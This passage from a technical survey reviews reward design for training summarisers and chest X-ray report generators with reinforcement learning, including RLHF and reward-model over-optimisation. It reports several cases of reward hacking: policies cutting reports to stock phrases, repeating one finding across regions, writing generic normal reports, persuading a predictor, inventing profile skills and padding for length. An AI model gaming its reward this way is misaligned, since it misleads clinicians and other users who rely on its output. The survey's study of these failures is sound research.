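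### Scoring a summary by its use

Another approach measures completeness indirectly, by testing whether a second model can use the summary to do a task. In *RLPF* (2024), a policy summarised a user's past activities, and a language model tried to predict the next one from the summary. The reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, plus a term for length. The prediction reward is verifiable because the record shows what the user did next. But it checks only the prediction, and a summary can help predict the next activity while leaving out much else.

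Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, used reconstruction instead. Their summariser condenses the history of an AI agent, such as its web searches or its attempts to fix a program, so that the agent doesn't have to reread everything. In training, they hid about half of the old history in blocks of roughly 512 tokens. A frozen model, one that the training does not change, tried to restore the missing blocks from the summary and the visible remainder. A judge model then estimated how much of each block the attempt recovered (recall) and how much of the attempt was correct (precision). The reward was:

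R = average of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

The first term can reach 2, so using the whole length allowance reduces the reward much less than losing information does. Precision discourages the second model from inventing details to fill gaps, which favours specific summaries.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a reward from a judge model that rated the summary directly. They kept the training data, the length penalty and the 2-billion-parameter starting model the same, then had an agent work from the resulting summaries.

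| Summaries given to the agent | Web research (F1) | Software problems solved | Questions about past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, full history instead | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Untrained summariser | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on direct ratings | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

On the first two tasks, summaries from the summariser trained with the reconstruction reward worked nearly as well as the full history, at about a quarter of the cost. But on chat questions about facts that had since changed, that summariser scored 0.43, while the one trained on direct ratings scored 0.71. This may be because the reconstruction reward gives as much credit for an outdated fact as for its replacement, since both were in the hidden history.

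This reward gives credit for keeping any information that helps to restore the text, whether or not anyone will need it. Half a page of routine program output can count as much as the user's one firm instruction. The evaluation also covered only agents, not human readers, and training used no KL penalty to keep the summaries close to ordinary prose, though this may not matter for an agent's memory.

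Prediction rewards, by contrast, favour whatever information one task needs. *RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to summarise hospital discharge notes. A second model read the summary together with the patient's coded records and predicted either readmission or the drugs prescribed at the next visit. The reward rose as the prediction error fell. On MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records, reinforcement learning raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.701 to 0.725. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted above a randomly chosen patient who was not. Gains on the other tasks and datasets were about the same size.

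The results are all prediction scores, so they do not show whether the summaries became better for a doctor to read. Suppose a note mentions a small lung nodule that needs a scan in a year. This is important for the next doctor to know but may do little to help predict readmission, so the policy gets little reward for keeping it. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues warn that the summaries may omit relevant information or introduce errors, and that nobody should base clinical decisions on the system alone.

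A system at the job platform LinkedIn shows how the exact form of a prediction reward can change what a policy selects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to condense a member's profile, job searches and applications into a short text. A larger frozen model then predicted from that text whether the member would apply for a particular job. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another used log-probabilities:

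R = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

If the predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, the first reward is already 1 and does not increase with greater confidence. The second is 0.20 at that probability and rises to 4.60 at 0.99. Arora and colleagues capped it at 6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9975. Up to that cap, the policy can therefore increase the second reward by raising the predictor's confidence in an answer that the predictor already gets right.

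They report that this produced a "selection effect": the summaries focused on the member's recent activity, which was decisive for the prediction, and neglected the other sources. One example repeated the member's interest in certain jobs several times and called their relevance "extremely high", which made it an argument to the predictor rather than a description of the member.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Coverage of sources (%) | Conciseness (%) |
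|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | 89.5 | 80.7 | 94 |
| Log-probability | 84.7 | 80.1 | 75 |

A judge model produced these ratings, and human annotators checked them. The ratings support the finding of repetition and lower accuracy. Coverage hardly changed, so the evidence that the policy neglected other sources comes mainly from the examples. A measure that counts a source as covered after one brief mention would not detect a change in emphasis.

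Even the simpler reward needed extra rules. Without a limit, the summaries grew rapidly, so Arora and colleagues added a penalty that increased with the square of the excess over 150 tokens. The policy also appended lists of jobs the member might like, until a penalty for writing more than one paragraph stopped this. With these rules, the summaries helped LinkedIn's own predictor more than the full text did. In a two-week test on the live site, job applications rose by 1.2 per cent.

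However, a summary can lead to useful predictions without being true, and the reward did not compare the summary with the profile. Given a profile that contained only a teacher's current role and education, the trained model added leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office as skills. Arora and colleagues regard such inferences as a way to fill in sparse profiles. They may be right for job recommendations, but in a summary that a person relied on, the additions would be unsupported claims. Twenty volunteers from LinkedIn nevertheless rated the summaries of their own data 4.05 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

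## Training experiments on radiology reports

Since 2019, developers of chest X-ray models have used rewards based on scores that compare clinical findings. These scores may be a safer reward than ROUGE because a policy can't raise them just by ending a report on a common word. The results depend heavily on which scores go into the reward and on how well the model wrote reports before reinforcement learning began.

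### Early rewards and the problem of length

*Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) rewarded a small network when the finding labels of its reports matched those of the references, and added a separate reward for wording. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the medical entities in generated and reference reports, and used an entailment model to detect contradictions. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) used RadGraph to include the relations between entities in the reward.

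Most early systems learned from one randomly sampled report per image, just as the 2017 ROUGE experiment learned from one sampled summary per news article. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) argue in *REVA-PO* that this made the updates noisy and limited how many alternatives the policy could explore. GRPO reduces both problems by sampling several reports per image.

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with DPO on pairs of reports, using an automatic score such as GREEN to pick the better report in each pair. This required no sampling during training. Gundersen and colleagues cite this work for a weakness of GREEN, which is that a policy can raise its score by writing longer reports.

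### One model, four rewards

Gundersen and colleagues started four training runs from the same supervised model and changed only the reward. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 512 images per step and eight reports per image. One reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU suited to scoring single texts. In the table, CheXbert F1 is calculated from the pooled labels of all the test reports, and every score except RadCliQ is out of 100.

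| Reward | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 53.3 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 59.2 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 61.6 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 59.2 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

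Training on RadGraph F1 cut the length of the reports by more than half, to 93 characters, and made every other score worse. A report of that length has room for little more than "The lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." Gundersen and colleagues describe this result as a strong sign of reward hacking.

The small rise in RadGraph F1 is harder to interpret because the reward was the "complete" variant of the score, which also requires an entity's relations to match, while the table shows the more lenient "partial" variant. The rewarded score may therefore have risen by much more than 1.1 points. Even so, the RadCliQ run reached 25.8 on the partial variant, although RadGraph F1 is only one component of RadCliQ.

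The formula for F1 may explain the short reports. As with ROUGE-L, adding an item raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. A stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" often meets that threshold, while a detail such as "mild, left basal" seldom matches under a strict matching rule. Gundersen and colleagues did not analyse which text the policy dropped. BERTScore and CheXbert similarity, the other components of RadCliQ, both fall when findings disappear, so they may have kept the RadCliQ policy from cutting as much text.

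The RadCliQ run also provides some evidence of real improvement. GREEN, which was not in the reward, rose by 3.6 points while the reports became 17 per cent shorter, so padding cannot explain the gain. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that length partly explains the slightly higher GREEN scores after training on BERTScore and GLEU.

Using GLEU as the reward raised the clinical scores almost as much as using RadCliQ, even though GLEU contains no medical knowledge. A clinical score is therefore not automatically a better reward than a score for wording. The supervised model already wrote plausible reports, so making them more similar to the reference reports usually meant getting more findings right.

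The same paper applied the RadCliQ reward to a general vision-language model without first fine-tuning it on X-ray reports. This model beat the supervised radiology model on RadCliQ and on two of its components, scoring 55.8 on BERTScore and 22.5 on RadGraph F1. It scored lower than the supervised model on GREEN (25.8 against 29.1), ROUGE-L and CheXbert F1, which a comparison on RadCliQ alone would have missed.

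### A reward made of finding labels

Lu and colleagues used CheXbert F1 as the main reward for a 3-billion-parameter model. They compared three ways of handling wording: ignoring it, adding BLEU-2 with a weight of 0.25 from the start, and adding BLEU-2 only in a second phase.

| Training | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Labels only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Labels and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
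| Labels first, then both | 0.516 | 0.097 |

The label reward raised CheXbert F1 by a third and halved BLEU-4. Adding a BLEU-2 reward in a second phase restored BLEU-4 without lowering F1. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the two rewards from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style. But F1 differs by only 0.006 between the mixed and two-phase training, which could easily be chance, so the evidence for two phases is mainly the difference in BLEU-4.

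Recall, the share of the reference's positive labels that the reports contained, rose from 0.386 to 0.614 in the final model. Precision also rose, from 0.441 to 0.493, which indicates that the policy did not simply list every possible disease. These figures come from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so they do not measure whether an effusion is on the correct side.

Lu and colleagues report GREEN, which was not in the reward, for eight systems. Their final model has the highest CheXbert F1, at 0.516, but the lowest GREEN, at 0.258. The rival system OISA, which learns from preference pairs that it generates itself, has a slightly lower CheXbert F1 of 0.504 and the highest GREEN, at 0.327. Lu and colleagues' own version trained on all the data had the same CheXbert F1 as the final model but scored 0.311 on GREEN. Without a GREEN score for the supervised model, it is unclear whether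 the label reward lowered GREEN or the score was already low before that reward was applied.

Labels are also a coarse reward for GRPO. In 35.5 per cent of groups, all eight reports earned the same reward, so those images provided no training signal. Lu and colleagues had the supervised model write ten reports for each image and calculated each label's standard deviation across them, which is 0 if the label appears in all ten reports and 0.5 if it appears in five. They summed these values for each image and favoured images with high totals. The share of groups with identical rewards fell to 16.9 per cent, and training on a fifth of the data reached the same CheXbert F1 as training on the full set.

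They also changed how GRPO assigns credit. Instead of giving every token in a report the same advantage, they multiplied the advantage by a weight:

weight of a token = 1 + its influence on CheXbert's output

A token's influence is the size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change to the token would alter the classifier's confidence in the diseases the reference mentions. "Effusion" gets a larger update than "there is". With all the data, weighting raised CheXbert F1 from 0.507 to 0.516 and GREEN from 0.261 to 0.311. With a fifth of the data, however, the full method scored lower on GREEN than plain GRPO (0.258 against 0.278), so the benefit on a metric outside the reward was not consistent.

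### The composite reward of UniRG-CXR

Liu and colleagues built the most elaborate reward of these experiments for their chest X-ray model, UniRG-CXR. After supervised fine-tuning on four datasets, the model went through two stages of GRPO, with 16 reports per image. The first stage used the weights from RadCliQ:

R₁ = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × CheXbert similarity + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

The second stage started from the best checkpoint of the first and added an error count from CheXprompt, the GPT-4 judge:

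R₂ = R₁ + 0.5 ÷ (1 + number of errors)

The paper also lists BLEU as a target but does not state its weight. The first stage had no KL penalty, but the second used one with a coefficient of 0.03 to keep the policy close to the first-stage model and stop it from over-optimising the judge's score.

The error term is worth 0.5 for a report without errors, 0.25 for one error and 0.17 for two. Removing a report's only error therefore adds 0.25, as much as raising RadGraph F1 by 0.66. Going from five errors to four adds only 0.017, as much as raising RadGraph F1 by 0.044, so the term gives little incentive to improve reports with many errors. It also counts a trivial error the same as a dangerous one.

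Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the recipe and measured the loss in 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better.

| Version | Loss compared with the full recipe |
|---|---|
| One stage, one score as the reward, no KL penalty | 11.4% |
| One stage, all scores combined, no KL penalty | 4.9% |
| Two stages, all scores combined, no KL penalty | 2.4% |

Combining the scores gave the largest gain, and separating the stages and adding the penalty each helped a little further. But the first stage optimises RadCliQ, so this comparison shows how to reach a high RadCliQ score, which may not be how to write the best reports.

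In a run without the error term, the number of errors that CheXprompt, a judge model, found on 1,024 validation images fluctuated without any lasting decline, whereas it fell steadily with the term. Training on the other scores did not reliably reduce these errors, even though RadCliQ's designers had fitted its weights to radiologists' error counts. Since CheXprompt supplied both the error term and the measurement, the decline in the full run is not independent evidence of fewer errors.

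In the supplement, Liu and colleagues compare UniRG-CXR with a model trained only on a judge's scores, using a set-up based on DR Tulu, a research agent trained with changing rubrics. UniRG-CXR scored 1.23 on 1/RadCliQ and the judge-trained model scored 0.77. This gap is weak evidence against judge rewards. RadCliQ rewards use of the references' wording, but the judge-trained model was not trained to use it, and a model that wrote accurate reports in its own words could still score much worse. A fair test would use a measure that neither model was trained on.

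### Matching sentences as sets

The order of findings in a report seldom matters. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, therefore treat a report as an unordered set of sentences. A fixed model turns every sentence into an embedding, and the distance between two sentences is half of one minus their cosine similarity. The Chamfer distance between two reports is the average of two means:

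- the mean distance from each generated sentence to the nearest reference sentence
- the mean distance from each reference sentence to the nearest generated sentence

The Hausdorff distance uses the single worst case instead of the means. The reward is one minus this distance, so it penalises both unsupported sentences and omissions.

Both the Chamfer and Hausdorff versions of this reward penalise a finding on the wrong side much less than a missing finding. If the sentences about a left and a right effusion have a similarity of 0.95, and the effusion and pneumothorax sentences have a similarity of 0.5, then version B of the effusion report, which puts the fluid on the wrong side, scores 0.99 under Chamfer and 0.98 under Hausdorff. A report containing only "No pneumothorax", which omits the effusion, scores 0.94 and 0.75.

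Gulluk and colleagues trained three small models on two datasets. On ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward raised the models' average RadGraph F1 from 0.234 to 0.254. On MIMIC-CXR, the Hausdorff reward raised average RadGraph F1 from 0.202 to 0.219 and average CheXbert F1 from 0.495 to 0.515. An exact-match reward slightly raised RadGraph F1 on ReXGradient but lowered all four main scores on MIMIC-CXR. The drop is what one would expect for a task with many acceptable wordings.

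Training the smallest model with the Chamfer reward on ReXGradient raised its BERTScore from 0.339 to 0.367 and its CheXbert F1 from 0.705 to 0.734, but lowered its RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224. Its reports became closer to the references in general meaning but matched fewer of their precise clinical relations.

### Reports that find nothing

A policy can also settle on one safe report for almost every patient. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the plain sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore, which compares medical entities by meaning. Without supervised fine-tuning on X-ray reports, the policy frequently wrote that there were no findings, which is often correct because normal X-rays far outnumber abnormal ones. Learning stalls once all the reports in a group are the same.

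Their remedy was to add corrected reports to the group. The policy writes five reports, and a program makes an edited copy of each. If the reference mentions an enlarged heart and the policy's report calls the heart normal, the program replaces the incorrect sentence with the reference's sentence. It can also delete an unsupported sentence or add a missing one. The edited copies usually get higher rewards, so rewards within the group differ again and the policy can learn from the difference. The method also uses Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

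| Training on MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | RaTEScore | GREEN (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.543 | 0.358 |
| GRPO only | 0.138 | 0.091 | 0.407 | 0.268 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.350 |
| Supervised, then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.296 | 0.546 | 0.363 |
| Supervised, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.383 |

GREEN scores barely reflected how poor the generic reports were. The policy trained with GRPO alone scored 0.268 on GREEN, higher than MedGemma's 0.225 in the same test, although MedGemma had a CheXbert F1 of 0.474. Generic reports get a low CheXbert F1 because the metric penalises missed positive findings.

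With supervised fine-tuning and edits, RadGraph F1 fell even though it was part of the reward, while GREEN, which was not, rose. The same happened on ReXGradient, where RadGraph F1 fell from 0.329 to 0.299 and GREEN rose from 0.443 to 0.476. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to RadGraph's sensitivity to exact wording, which supervised training teaches directly. In similar results from Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on BERTScore and CheXbert similarity but had a lower RadGraph F1 (0.198 against 0.236).

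Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows that a quality left out of the reward can get worse. On a small dataset, they first rewarded only RaTEScore and RadGraph F1. CheXbert F1 averaged over the 14 labels, which gives rare diseases as much weight as common ones, fell from 5.3 to 3.6 per cent. Adding pooled CheXbert F1 to the reward raised the average to 6.1 per cent but slightly lowered the other scores. A further bonus for naming rare conditions lowered the average to 5.5 per cent, so adding terms did not always help.

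### Correct boxes with the same finding in each

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) rewards the steps before the report. The model first lists regions of the chest, draws a box around each and describes what the image shows there, then writes the report. The location reward is the average overlap between the model's boxes and the reference boxes. The factual reward is the RadGraph F1 of the regional descriptions, and a region receives it only if its overlap exceeds 0.25.

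Box overlap is about the closest thing to a verifiable reward in this task. When it was the only reward, the policy found the regions correctly but gave identical findings for different regions. A box around the left lung base received full credit whether the text beside it mentioned an effusion or repeated a sentence about the heart. Musinguzi and colleagues call this reward hacking but do not report how often it occurred.

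They compared the rewards in shorter runs on a quarter of the training data.

| Rewards | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 | 5.36 | 28.85 | 55.22 |
| Location only | 20.68 | 6.63 | 28.46 | 52.30 |
| Facts only | 20.27 | 4.69 | 26.87 | 54.27 |
| Both | 23.73 | 7.89 | 32.25 | 55.25 |

METEOR is another score for shared wording. The facts-only run did worse than the run with neither reward on all four measures, including RadGraph F1, on which its reward was based. Musinguzi and colleagues suggest that the policy earned credit for correct findings attached to the wrong regions, and that this reinforced false associations. However, the paper gives identical figures for a run that tested the overlap rule with a threshold of zero, so it is unclear which set-up produced them.

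Rewarding the description only when the location was correct worked better than using either reward alone, but the threshold had to be chosen carefully. At 0.5, too few regions qualified for the description reward early in training, and RadGraph F1 was 20.21. The final report also needed its own reward, because without one the policy listed "a left pleural effusion" and "a right pleural effusion" separately where a radiologist would write "bilateral pleural effusion".

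### A crude reward that improved clinical scores

Guo and colleagues used BLEU-4 as their only reward, and the clinical scores rose along with it, despite the risk of repeating the failures of ROUGE. Reinforcement learning increased BLEU-4 from 0.118 to 0.143, F1 on 14 finding labels from 0.474 to 0.506 and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246.

Before this stage, Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy with hints from a disease classifier, which raised recall from 0.353 to 0.431. They also constrained the policy more carefully than usual, using a KL penalty that was weaker for good reports that the reference model would have been unsure about and stronger for bad ones. At fixed intervals, they reset both the policy and the reference model to the checkpoint with the best validation score. Training collapsed after about 6,000 steps without these resets, and the reward fell towards zero early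 on when they removed the KL penalty.

RadGraph F1 was part of the validation score that chose the checkpoints, so it was not a fully held-out measure. The finding labels were not part of that score, so the improvement on them is good evidence that even a reward for wording can help when the policy is good at the start of training and its developers stop it from drifting. The result also fits Gundersen and colleagues' run with GLEU.

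### How independent the held-out measures are

These gains suggest that a partial reward doesn't always damage what it omits. GREEN scores improved after training on RadCliQ and after EditGRPO, and Liu and colleagues report that UniRG-CXR also improved on RaTEScore, which was not in its reward. But almost every measure compares the output with the same reference used to compute the reward, so RadCliQ and GREEN can agree even when that reference is wrong.

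The scores also share tools. RadGraph is part of RadCliQ and helped produce GREEN's training data. A policy that exploits a weakness in a shared tool may gain on several scores at once.

Gulluk and colleagues showed that selecting reports for their resemblance to ordinary reports can raise scores. They had existing models write several reports for each X-ray and chose the one closest to the training reports as a whole. The selection used neither the image nor that patient's reference report. For GPT-4o mini with one of the prompts, it raised RadGraph F1 from 0.167 to 0.216, BERTScore from 0.292 to 0.326 and CheXbert F1 from 0.699 to 0.722, compared with choosing at random. These are the best results among many distance rules, so they overstate what a rule fixed in advance would achieve. Gulluk and colleagues argue that the selection removes implausible findings, which would be a real improvement.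 It may also favour the usual style of the references, and the scores don't distinguish between these effects.

Tests on data from other hospitals remove part of this doubt, because learning one hospital's habits helps a policy less there. Zhang and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest-GR, a Spanish dataset with reports translated into English. The average over all their measures was 0.174 for the supervised model, 0.193 after Dr. GRPO and 0.260 after EditGRPO. On a dataset from Indiana, the averages were 0.403, 0.416 and 0.435. These averages include the scores used as rewards, but different radiologists wrote the reference reports.

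Checking the reports against the images would be even more independent. Four radiologists who could see the X-rays rated UniRG-CXR above three other models, but they did not rate its supervised checkpoint, so their ratings do not isolate the effect of the reward.

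## Training experiments with learned preferences and overall ratings

CheXbert F1, support scores and the other rewards above each measure a quality that a designer chose. The main alternative is to ask people which of two texts is better, let them choose the criteria, and train a model to predict their answers. OpenAI researchers applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to summaries in 2019 and 2020. A cheaper variant is to ask a judge model for one overall rating.

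### Learning a reward from comparisons

A labeller reads an article and two summaries of it, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, gives the summaries scores r_A and r_B. Training treats the difference between the scores as a prediction:

- probability that the labeller picks A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))
- loss = −ln(predicted probability of the summary the labeller picked)

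If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability for A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, which raises the scores of the kinds of summary people tend to choose. The trained model can score any new summary without a reference text.

The difference between two scores reflects what share of labellers prefer each output, but not their reasons. If 60 per cent pick output A over output B, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. If half want a brief summary and half want a detailed one, the best-fitting difference is 0, as it would be if nobody cared about length.

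### Summarisers that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four summaries, and the loss compared the chosen summary with all four. The researchers collected 60,000 labels for each dataset and retrained the reward model as the policy changed.

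The resulting policies copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news. Labellers still preferred their summaries to the human-written references for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles. Copying made the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries had no unsupported statements, compared with 8 and 19 from a supervised model. The researchers had asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction against copying.

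Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source even to the trained policies' summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it is quick. On Reddit posts, labellers and researchers chose the same summary out of four only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance and about 60 per cent between researchers. The policy had learned what the labellers rewarded, so asking the same labellers to evaluate it could not reveal the problem.

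### Better than the references, up to a point

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more work into the labels. They trained each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room and had labellers write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post. They collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of a test set of summary pairs, and researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent.

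The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Training used PPO, the older method in which a second model predicts the expected reward, with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, correcting for length lowered the figure by about five points, to about 65 per cent. The references were the posters' own summaries, an easier standard than the work of hired writers, but the comparison with supervised training doesn't depend on that. Separate ratings of coverage, accuracy and coherence all improved, and coverage improved most.

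The larger reward model had learned distinctions that word-matching scores miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, which leaves most of the words in place, the model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. It also favoured summaries that labellers had slightly improved about as often as other people did (83 against 84 per cent). On pairs of summaries written by a trained policy, reward models agreed with labellers 62 per cent of the time. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 50 per cent of these pairs, which is chance level, down from 57 per cent on the supervised models' summaries.

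To test how far a policy could safely optimise this reward, the researchers trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model with different KL penalties. Labellers judged the summaries to be better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, they judged them to be worse while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One policy ended at a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Averaged over a 48-token summary, this means a typical token was more than a hundred times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model.

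### The curve of over-optimisation

Tracing this rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the large model's score.

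They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the true score R:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

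α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and each method has its own values. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −1.25 |

The score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and is back at its starting level by 148. Under the second formula, the score returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, for any positive α and β. For best-of-n, the ratio is 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

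Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

One example shows the limits of using a large reward model in place of human judges. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a true score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a true score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The large model, which assigns the true scores, scores riddles imperfectly. The curves therefore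 measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, not how far the large one departs from people.

Training without a separate reward model shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to models trained directly on preference pairs with methods such as DPO. The formula closely matched how often GPT-4 preferred their outputs.

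Later work asks how far the policy should move, given the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01, and M is 64,832, the number of comparisons in the Reddit dataset. The logarithm is then 7.2, so increasing K beyond 7.2 does not raise the ceiling above 3.79. With ten times as many comparisons, the ceiling would rise to only 4.35.

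In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of ln M. The trend held even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, and the theory treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw. The theory supports setting a tighter KL limit when data are scarce, but the value of p for summaries is unknown.

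Tightly limiting how far the policy can move also has a drawback. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that PPO keeps the policy close to both the starting model, through the KL penalty, and its own recent version, through a cap on each update. As these two models move apart, the policy has less room to stay near both. Measuring the penalty against a blend of the two raised the policy's win rate over the starting model from 81 to 88 per cent on a test of helpfulness. A judge model picked the winners, so any biases it has also affect the result.

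### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how policies increase a learned reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: answers to general questions, answers to technical questions, and conversations. They then grouped the outputs by length in 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. Any gain beyond that came from longer outputs.

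They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content altogether:

R = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer earns 0.64 and a 156-token answer earns 1. The last two columns of the table show how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred each policy's output to the starting model's.

| Task | Reward gain at equal length (% of total) | Win rate, learned reward (%) | Win rate, length reward (%) |
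|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2 | 58 | 56 |
| Technical questions | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| Conversations | 27 | 63 | 64 |

The 2 per cent figure is shaky because the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15 per cent, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

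The simulated annotators may also like long answers, but length alone does not seem to fully explain the win rates. On general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48 per cent, while the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to lengthen them with more description.

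They traced the bias mainly to the reward models. On general questions, the standard reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5 per cent of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. After they balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, close to chance, so the reward model had apparently learned little about those answers besides their length.

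Learned rewards were also biased towards length in summarisation, where a length limit restrains the policy. When an edit improved a Reddit summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 63 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time. Length differences explained about a third of the advantage of human feedback over supervised training. For a radiology report with no fixed length limit, such a reward would favour a longer list of normal findings.

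More recently, Wang and colleagues have grouped length with flattery and formatting as "survivor features", traits that remain visible in the score after a reward model has condensed many reasons for a preference into one number. They argue that policies amplify these traits because producing them is easier than doing the task better. In the experiments on direct preference training, correcting the objective for length changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

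### One overall rating from a judge model

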